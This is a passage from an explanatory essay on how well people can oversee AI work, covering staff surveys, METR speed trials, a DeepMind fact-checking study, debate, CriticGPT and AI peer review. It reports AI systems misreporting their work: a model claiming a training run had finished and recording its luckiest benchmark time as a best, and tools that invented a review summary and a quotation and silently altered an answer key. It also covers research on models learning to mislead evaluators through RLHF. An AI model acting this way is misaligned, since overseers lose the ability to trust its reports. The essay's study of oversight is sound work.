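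A third group agreed that they were losing skills and didn't mind. "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer," one said, adding that the skills weren't needed now and could come back if they ever were. Another said they had lost only minor abilities, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. Someone else objected to the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that programming will one day go back to how it was. Several pointed out that this has happened before. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and hardly anyone wants to go back now that modern languages do it for them. One engineer remarked, though, that most programmers no longer understand memory in any depth.

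The comparison with older languages works well for writing code but less well for checking it. Programmers can forget how memory works because the software that manages it is almost never wrong, whereas Claude made mistakes often enough that staff said they kept checking its work. Whether the unworried employees are right therefore depends on who or what finds the model's errors. If automatic tests and other models come to find them more reliably than people do, losing the skill would do little harm.

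The claim that lost skills would come back is also plausible. The Finnish accountants recovered theirs, but only after a gap in their work had gone unnoticed for two years.

Engineers who are enthusiastic about learning faster with AI and those who are worried may both be describing their own experience accurately. An engineer who would never have touched a database without Claude will probably learn something about databases, even if she learns less per hour than she would have by working through the manual. She may also be losing skill in the area where she used to be the expert. That trade could suit a product team but be bad for reviewing an alignment experiment, where a deep understanding of one system can matter more than slight familiarity with five.

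The interviews can't settle any of this. Anthropic asked its own employees about its own product, and their answers weren't anonymous. About half of the survey responses came from open invitations on the company's messaging system. The rest came from 207 people whom the researchers approached directly, 31% of whom replied. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond. People with strong feelings about Claude, in either direction, were probably more likely to take part. Nobody tested the staff without Claude or counted how many of Claude's errors they caught, so the study records what people believed about their skills.

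### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests that such beliefs can be far off. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Fortune reports that the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, but tasks took them 19% longer with AI. Thomas Kwa of METR writes that afterwards they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster (Kwa, 2026).

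They were therefore wrong by about 40 percentage points about something that can be timed, in work they had just finished. It is harder for people to judge whether their skill at finding bugs has declined over a year, because they don't notice the bugs they miss. This weakens the testimony of the staff who felt their skills were fading as much as that of the staff who felt they were learning faster.

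Anthropic responded to the METR result by arguing that AI slowed those developers on large projects they knew very well, the kind of work its own staff said they did not give to Claude. That is a fair defence of the estimate that staff were 50% more productive, but it is irrelevant to whether staff could tell how their skills were changing.

The slowdown finding is out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers both figures unreliable and probably underestimates of the speedup. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they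 did not want to do without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also deterred some people. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but can't say by how much.

That reluctance will also make unaided performance harder to measure. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway. About a quarter still did after explicit warnings, so the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Alignment researchers who use AI all day may be just as unwilling to give it up for a few weeks, and those who volunteer would probably be the ones who depend on it least.

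People's estimates of their own gains have kept rising. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ if AI mostly helps with tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, though they may have corrected too much. METR (2026) separately analyzed transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimated that they did tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code. It treated those numbers as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

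### What staff noticed in 2026

Anthropic has continued to survey its staff for its system cards. In the February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. For Claude Mythos Preview two months later, the average estimate was that staff were about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what that figure means and how far Anthropic endorses it. Anthropic warned against reading it as a fourfold speedup of research and estimated that overall progress had less than doubled.

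The Mythos card also has some evidence on judgment. In the first weeks of internal use, employees made several claims that the model had delivered a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had given it. Anthropic looked only into positive claims, so it could hardly have found cases where people had given the model too little credit. Even so, people who work on these systems for a living had overrated the model's contributions until Anthropic checked them.

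In a separate survey of 18 staff on the model's strengths and limits, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Respondents listed research taste and checking its own work among its main weaknesses.

The card gives examples of those weaknesses. In one session, the user found four factual errors in a technical tutorial the model had written, then requested another check, which found four more bugs, including a function that did not exist. Later in the session, the model reported that a training run had finished. When the user doubted this, the model found that it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. The run's loss, a measure of prediction error, was also too high for a finished run. In another case, the model had finished speeding up a program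 and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code. It recorded the luckiest time, 7.473 microseconds, as a new best, although its own notes gave a stable median of about 7.58.

Noticing these errors required knowing what a finished training run looks like, or why the fastest of many identical runs means nothing. That is the kind of skill the worried employees had in mind, and these users evidently still had it. But Anthropic picked the examples from internal reports of problems with Claude, so they include only errors that somebody noticed and can't show what share of all errors staff caught.

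There is also much more to check than there used to be. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024, and asks how much more research this represents. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's output is

*Y* = *c*^*β* × *o*^(1 − *β*),

where *c* is the amount of code, *o* is everything else the researcher produces and *β* is the share of time that went into coding before AI. If *β* is one half, *o* stays the same and *c* grows eightfold, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central guess is lower, around 2.5, because AI-written code may be wordier and people now write code that is barely worth having. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

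For judgment, the eightfold increase matters more than the 2.8. If people spend as long reading code as before, each line gets an eighth of the attention, and if they double their reading time, it gets a quarter. Kwa raises the possibility that researchers with very fast agents no longer have time to read any of the code. Some of the harm is starting to show outside Anthropic. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. Part of that faster growth may come from the volume of code.

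## Fact-checkers assisted by a Google DeepMind model

When AI systems produce more than people can read, someone has to decide which parts people will check. A second AI could check everything and send people only the cases it is unsure about. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on a simple oversight task, deciding whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were true. They also tested what the AI should show people to help them decide.

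The study is part of research on *scalable oversight*, which uses AI to help people supervise AI work they could not judge well alone. Google DeepMind calls it *amplified oversight*. The researchers were looking for complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that this is hard to achieve when the AI is already the better judge. People working with CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out faults in code, had not achieved it.

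### How the checker works

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might state that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three people specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the correct answer.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked through five steps.

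1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It picks out the most relevant quotes, which must match the search results word for word.
4. It explains whether the quotes support each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim does.

A language model can reach a different verdict each time it rates a sentence, so the checker makes 50 attempts at each one. A program discards attempts that break the required format, which leaves about 33 on average. The most common verdict among those becomes the checker's answer, and its *confidence* is the share of them that reached that verdict. If 20 of 33 attempts rate a sentence accurate, the answer is "accurate" with a confidence of 61%. Confidence can't fall below 50%, because there are only two verdicts.

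Confidence measures how consistent the checker is, not how often it is right. A checker that kept finding the same misleading web page could reach the same wrong verdict 33 times. Confidence was useful here because verdicts happened to be correct more often when more of the attempts agreed.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers paid 475 people recruited through the online platform Prolific to rate the sentences without the checker's help, though they could search the web. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the checker's accuracy.

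Jain and colleagues then combined the checker's verdicts with the raters'. They kept the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote for the rest, which came to 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On those sentences, the raters' vote was right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. The combination was right on 89.3% of all the sentences, significantly better than the checker alone.

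The improvement is about 30 sentences. It may be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best on these same sentences. But a range of other thresholds also beat the checker, so the result doesn't depend on that choice.

In the MASAI trial, which also used AI scores to direct people's effort, at least one radiologist read each mammogram. Here, people would review only the 280 sentences on which the checker was unsure. It was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences on which it was confident, more than half of all its errors, so the combined accuracy would have been only about 93.5% even if people had judged the other 280 perfectly.

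### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers next tested whether the checker could help people judge the doubtful sentences, even though it was worse at judging them than people were. They divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different parts of the checker's output, such as its search results, selected quotes, reasoning, verdicts or confidence. The last group saw a debate made up of one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. All the assisted groups also saw warnings that the output could be misleading.

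| What raters saw | Average accuracy | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

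These figures are averages for individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences, so the unaided average is lower than the majority vote's. The 45% is calculated from the other numbers in its row.

Showing an explanation with the verdict helped most when the checker was right and did great harm when it was wrong. Raters who saw a wrong verdict with an explanation did worse than random guessing, which is clear over-reliance. Adding the confidence score did not prevent this, even though the score was low for all of these sentences. A wrong verdict shown alone seemed to do less harm, and the drop in accuracy in that group could be due to chance.

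Search results with quotes were the only form of help that raised accuracy when the checker was right without lowering it when the checker was wrong. With this help, accuracy was 79.3% when the checker was right and 64.0% when the checker was wrong. The checker was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so average accuracy should be about 73.3%, which matches the reported figure.

Two things could plausibly explain why the quotes worked better alone. Raters who saw no verdict had to work out for themselves what the quotes showed. The checker may also sometimes have found good evidence but misinterpreted it, and a rater could then reach the right answer from the same quotes. The researchers could not separate these explanations because they classified each case by whether the final verdict was right and did not judge the quality of the evidence.

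Raters took longer with every form of assistance than without it, and those who saw quoted evidence were among the slowest. Paying for accuracy did not stop raters from over-relying on the checker. When the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for getting at least 80% right, unaided raters did better on the sentences the checker had got wrong, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus.

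If the accuracy rates in the table stayed the same, adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts would give raters a higher average accuracy than quotes alone only if the checker was right more than about 74% of the time. With a checker that was right 90% of the time, raters would average about 82% with the reasoning and verdicts and 78% with quotes alone. A team that looked only at average accuracy would therefore add the reasoning and verdicts, even though raters would then catch about 45 of every 100 errors the checker made, compared with 64 with quotes alone.

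The evidence for quotes is weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared nine forms of assistance with the same unaided group. Even if none had any effect, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one would differ from the unaided group as clearly as quotes did.

### Other tests of verdicts and evidence

An Australian experiment gives the result some independent support. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw three passages that a search program had selected, and a third saw a language model's explanation of why each detail was right or wrong.

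| What people saw | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Errors caught (calculated) | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | About 74% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | About 81% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | About 40% | 25 seconds |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People with AI explanations caught only about half as many errors as those with passages, but they also rejected fewer correct answers. The explanations were an especially hard test because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. On lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, people did best with the full text, though the advantage over passages could be due to chance.

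A Danish experiment found no such harm from explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight claims or do more research. Everyone could open two evidence documents with a click. People used the AI's wrong verdicts about 36% of the time without an explanation and 32% or 39% of the time with one, depending on the type, but none of these differences was significant. Every group saw the AI's verdict and confidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without a verdict. Explanations did reduce how much people read. The likelihood of opening all the evidence was 83% without explanations and 55% to 57% with them.

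Verdicts can also work well if they come from an accurate AI and people can check them quickly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked whether debt-collection cases met a list of legal requirements. Half of the reviews used an assistant that gave a verdict on each requirement, along with quotes from the case files. Those reviews were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time. The students caught most of the assistant's errors, though they accepted some that unaided students had caught.

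The assistant was right between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, and beat unaided students on every requirement, whereas the checker was wrong on 40% of the sentences that Jain and colleagues' raters worked on. The legal result therefore fits the calculation that verdicts raise average accuracy when the AI is right often enough. Students could also confirm many of the legal answers, such as the date of a last payment, from one line of a document.

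### Showing both sides

In debate, one of the best-known proposals for scalable oversight, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. The theory is that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can expose its flaws. In the DeepMind study, the debate group averaged 64.9%, slightly below the unaided group and significantly below those who saw quotes. The debates didn't cause over-reliance, but they also didn't help when the checker was right.

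This was a weak version of debate. Each side made its whole case at once and never answered the other. Raters had to read about twice as much text as in the next longest condition, and may have ignored much of it. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides.

Debates in which AIs reply to each other may work better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. Human judges chose the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

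That result is encouraging for debate, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% people would get by guessing. The judges also started below 50%, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief. The comparison was also harsh on the single adviser, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer in half of the sessions, while an ordinary assistant would usually be right.

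In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic adviser. They gave people questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them it was usually but not always right. Half of the 192 participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before questioning it freely. The arguments improved their accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people who saw GPT-4's answers and then researched them online became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. Access to evidence may therefore help less once people have seen an answer, because they can interpret what they find as support for it.

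### When the raters improved

To measure how well people and the checker could do together, Jain and colleagues reran the quotes condition with enough raters to take majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Combining these votes with the checker's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people worked unaided.

Some of that two-point gain probably came from practice. The researchers opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, and they had no new unaided group for comparison. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool had an individual accuracy of 82.7% across all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Combining their majority vote on the doubtful sentences with the checker's verdicts gave 90.3%, so about half of the gain might have appeared without any quotes.

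In that later round, the quotes no longer made a clear difference. Combined accuracy was 90.5% with them and 90.3% without. Showing the checker's full output, including verdicts and confidence, now lowered average individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

A likely reason is that practised raters had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the quotes added little. Like the strongest mammogram readers, they could also lose more accuracy by following a checker that was often wrong on these cases.

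The raters may have improved for reasons other than practice. Those who kept coming back may have been better at the task or more interested in it from the start. Some may have recognised sentences from earlier rounds, since the researchers used the same set throughout. Unaided raters could also search the web, and online tools may have improved between rounds. Following the same individuals over time, with new sentences in each round, would help separate these possibilities.

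Unaided accuracy in the pool rose even though many people in it had worked with the checker in earlier rounds, so there is no sign here that AI assistance weakened their unaided judgment. However, the researchers did not compare people who had used the checker a lot with people who had never used it. Participants also used it for at most a few hours in each round, far less than an alignment researcher who works with a model every day.

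A research team's test of an assistant can go out of date even if the assistant stays the same. An interface that helped new staff might be useless to them a year later, or make them worse, and the team wouldn't know without testing them again with and without it.

### Beyond facts that people can look up

A follow-up study led by Jain suggests that sending doubtful cases to people works less well on other kinds of task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined GPT-5-mini's answers with those of more than 420 people recruited online. The 1,886 questions covered specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and detecting deception. On one set of short factual questions, GPT-5-mini was right 98.3% of the time and the participants' majority vote 81.7%. The researchers left that set out of the combination because people could add almost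 nothing.

On the remaining questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, people's majority vote 49.9% and the best combination 69.3%. The 0.4-point gain over the AI alone is too small for a study of this size to distinguish from no gain. People could have corrected the AI on only 8.9% of the questions, where it was wrong and they were right. The AI's confidence was little help in identifying those questions. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

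In one set of conversations, people detected deception about as well as the AI, but they spotted manipulation while the AI spotted technical threats. A good way of choosing between their judgments could have used both strengths, but confidence gave no guidance about which to believe. This is a serious problem for overseeing AI, because people seemed to have something different to offer in detecting deception.

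Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. Showing people its two most likely answers, with brief explanations, raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but made no clear difference when it was wrong. Splitting each question into smaller ones helped with some factual and reading tasks but not with deception. In one type of failure, the AI split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

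The task in the DeepMind study was much easier than alignment research. Each item was a single sentence, and trained raters could establish the correct answer by looking it up. An alignment experiment may depend on dozens of connected decisions, and researchers usually can't look up whether its conclusion is right. The raters were also crowd workers rather than experts. Researchers might find better evidence and be harder to mislead, but the later rounds suggest that they might also benefit less from the assistance.

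Showing evidence without a verdict could still be useful in alignment research. A model might pick out ten transcripts in which an AI behaved oddly, or the lines of code that compute a score, and leave the researcher to interpret them. But the model would still select what the researcher sees. The word-for-word check in the DeepMind study guarantees that the quotes are real, but the most important one could still be missing. If a model leaves out the one transcript that would change the conclusion, the researcher has the same problem as a radiologist whose software has failed to mark a cancer on a mammogram.

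## Reviewing code and papers that a model wrote

Reviewing a program or a research paper is harder than checking a single fact. It is harder still if a model wrote the work, because the reviewer can't assume that anyone thought each step through.

### Giving the reviewer a critic

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether CriticGPT, a model built to find faults, could help people review code. The model is now mainly of historical interest, but OpenAI measured separately what people caught alone, what the model caught alone and what they caught together.

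OpenAI wanted to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those they rated highly. If raters miss a bug in the model's code, training rewards the buggy code.

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. One contractor replaced a line that created several separate empty lists with one that repeated the same list, so editing any of them changed them all. Contractors also tested each bug on an early critic model and were supposed to find bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.

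The contractors who reviewed the code had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. They could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to short reviews, since contractors working alone made fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know the libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

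But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. When contractors started from its comments and edited them, their reviews were far more complete than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own reviews. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. Contractors often deleted its comments but less often added new ones, so they seem to have mainly filtered out false alarms, and probably would not have caught a bug that CriticGPT missed.

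AI critiques also helped people evaluate summaries in an earlier OpenAI experiment. People who read the critiques noticed the intended flaw in 45% of deliberately misleading summaries, up from 27% without help, but still missed it in more than half.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with its comments, and in 24% of cases agreed that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. When a second contractor reviewed answers rated flawless without seeing any comments, they reached that conclusion only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some contractors may also have accepted a false criticism.

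The critic was least useful where people most needed help. McAleese and colleagues collected ChatGPT's attempts at hard programming-contest problems until they had one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Contractors then had 20 minutes to decide which was correct without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this was because ChatGPT had made many attempts at each problem, while the critic had made only one attempt at each critique.

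The planted bugs may also have been a poor guide to natural ones. Training on them taught the critic not to report many kinds of error that contractors had rarely planted. OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. OpenAI's newer code reviewer has access to the whole project. Developers can tell it to report only the most serious and certain faults or as many as possible, so they still have to choose between more missed bugs and more false alarms.

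### Training for approval

Training can also change which mistakes a model makes, by removing the ones that people notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) explains this by distinguishing whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and how it rates on an automatic score that imitates the person's verdict. Developers train on the automatic score because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. A model can raise that score by getting more answers right or by producing wrong answers that a person would accept, and the second can happen without anyone intending it.

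Wen and colleagues trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs for contest-style problems. For each task, people judged the model's outputs on 250 questions, both before and after training. The 35 freelancers who judged arguments had three minutes for each, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run the code.

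| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, score built for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general-purpose score | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved them more often. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

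The programs suggest how this happened. Evaluators usually tried a few simple inputs, so Wen and colleagues imitated them in training by rewarding the model for any program that passed a benchmark's two easiest tests. After training, incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes evaluators checked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program from the model before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find. Evaluators tried at least as hard on the later programs, spending 558 seconds on each compared with 540 before.

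These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit, and may account for much of what Wen and colleagues found. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still consider it clearly true in theory, and already seen in practice, that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

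The critique mostly concerns how the models came to write convincing wrong answers. The evaluators still judged the models' outputs, so the experiment is some evidence that people approve a bad program when it passes the few tests they think of. The experiment is weak evidence that normal training makes such programs more common.

The episode is itself an example of research code misleading reviewers. The original paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and someone who read only the paper could hardly have found faults in its code. A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, adds that Claude Fable 5 also found shortened inputs and several possible bugs in the training algorithm. These findings were unchecked, so they could be real bugs or invented ones of the kind CriticGPT reported.

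### Reviewers outside their field

People sometimes have to judge work they couldn't have done themselves. In the online-research experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own view, then saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question before deciding. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look into to test its answer.

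Participants who received the list were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 74% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so after about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than someone who accepted every answer it gave. In the team's earlier experiment, people who read arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, people who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, and the model alone was right 75% of the time.

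The list's poor quality was part of the problem. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, they thought only 55% would help.

The participants' comments help to explain why they grew more confident even in GPT-4's wrong answers. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was right. That is reasonable for an expert who knows where a contradiction would appear, but a non-expert may search in the wrong places, find no contradiction, and take that as confirmation. Still, participants' views moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones.

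Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people chatting with a model beat both the model and people working alone. The original paper credited strategies such as cross-examining the model. But on general-knowledge questions, people who answered correctly exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly, and people who sent none did best. Many may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't.

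That strategy can produce complementarity without any skill at finding errors. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and the model is right 75% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person accepts the model's answers to the other 80, the team gets 80 right, compared with 75 for the model alone. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the same strategy adds only 0.2 to the model's score of 99. The message counts don't prove that people did this, because they may have chatted longer about harder questions. Still, a high team score isn't evidence that people checked the model's answers.

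### A hundred errors in ten papers

Other models might be able to find a model's errors when non-experts can't. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The first errors were too easy, and the systems found nearly all of them. Litvak then made harder ones, often by deleting text. One paper lost a statistical step that its analysis needed, and another lost the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

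| System | Planted errors caught | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

These are the best system, the worst, and four of the nine in between. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial reviewing services. All the reviews date from March to June 2026, so newer models would probably do better.

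Together, the systems caught 93 of the errors. Running the same model three times caught no more errors, but adding a different model often did. Litvak concludes that models' mistakes are only partly related and that pooling their reviews is a powerful way to find problems.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about whether the researchers had reported every measure, and no system flagged their absence. A careful reviewer should ask about both, because a team that tries many measures and reports only the successful ones can make a chance result look like a discovery. Omissions are easy to miss because nothing on the page points to them, just as nothing points a radiologist to a cancer that mammography software has failed to mark. An alignment paper might likewise leave out how many versions of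 a test the team tried before one gave a clear result.

The omissions also limit how much pooling can help. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, only about one error in 6,500 would have escaped all of them. In fact, seven in 100 did, so the systems shared some blind spots. Shared blind spots would matter even more in a safety assessment that draws on many papers reviewed in the same way.

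Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning made about 51 comments on each paper, and about seven of them matched planted errors. The other 44 might describe real faults in the original papers or imaginary ones. A researcher who spent five minutes on each comment would need more than four hours per paper. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, although many must have been duplicates. Someone still has to sort through them, as CriticGPT's contractors did.

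The test has other limits. A language model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked the results. No humans reviewed the same papers, so the scores don't show whether AI reviewers are better or worse than human ones. Litvak cites a study by Chenhao Tan's group that planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. The best system in that study found 71.6% of the errors, so the result doesn't seem specific to psychology.

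### The errors that one researcher caught

In ordinary research, nobody knows how many errors there are to find. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) gives an unusually frank list of the errors that AI tools introduced into one project.

Lee tested whether six language models could tell writers' ages from their writing. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, each wrote a few lines by hand about happiness. Lee showed the models all three answers and asked which student had written each. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, and most of the models often attributed that answer to one of the adults.

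Lee used AI tools for coding and analysis. The tools made up a summary of a code review, changed the answer key without flagging the change, and invented a quotation as supporting evidence. Lee also introduced a bug in the code that read the models' responses, and the bug briefly produced a false result. Manual checks caught all four errors before publication, and Lee reports that none of them affects the results.

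The altered answer key could have done the most damage. Lee does not say what the tool changed, but suppose it had credited the 17-year-old's answer to the 28-year-old. The choices the models made when they saw the answers without context show what would have happened.

| Model | Correct with the true key | Correct with the altered key |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 33 of 36 (92%) | 3 of 36 (8%) |
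| GPT-4o | 8 of 42 (19%) | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| DeepSeek V4 | 4 of 42 (10%) | 25 of 42 (60%) |

The best model would have become the worst, and the analysis would have run without an error message. A reader might have found the result suspicious or interesting.

Lee's key had only three entries, so anyone who thought to check it could do so in seconds. A study with thousands of entries would need an automatic comparison with a protected copy. An invented quotation is also easy to catch by searching the transcripts for the exact words. The made-up review summary is more worrying because it appeared to record a check, so a researcher who believed it would have had less reason to look at the code.

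The list shows that a careful person can catch serious errors, but it doesn't show what share of them Lee caught. A paper can report only the errors its author found, so Lee may have missed none beyond these four, or ten more.

A second, independent checker would allow a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose one person finds six errors and another finds five, with three in common. The second person found half of the first person's errors, which suggests that their five are about half of a total of ten. Together they found eight, so about two probably remain. This assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. If some are nearly invisible to both checkers, like the omissions in Litvak's papers, the estimate will be too low.

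### Twice as many code changes

Evidence from a mid-sized software company is more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double code changes per engineer within a year. The monthly average rose from 21.2 changes per developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

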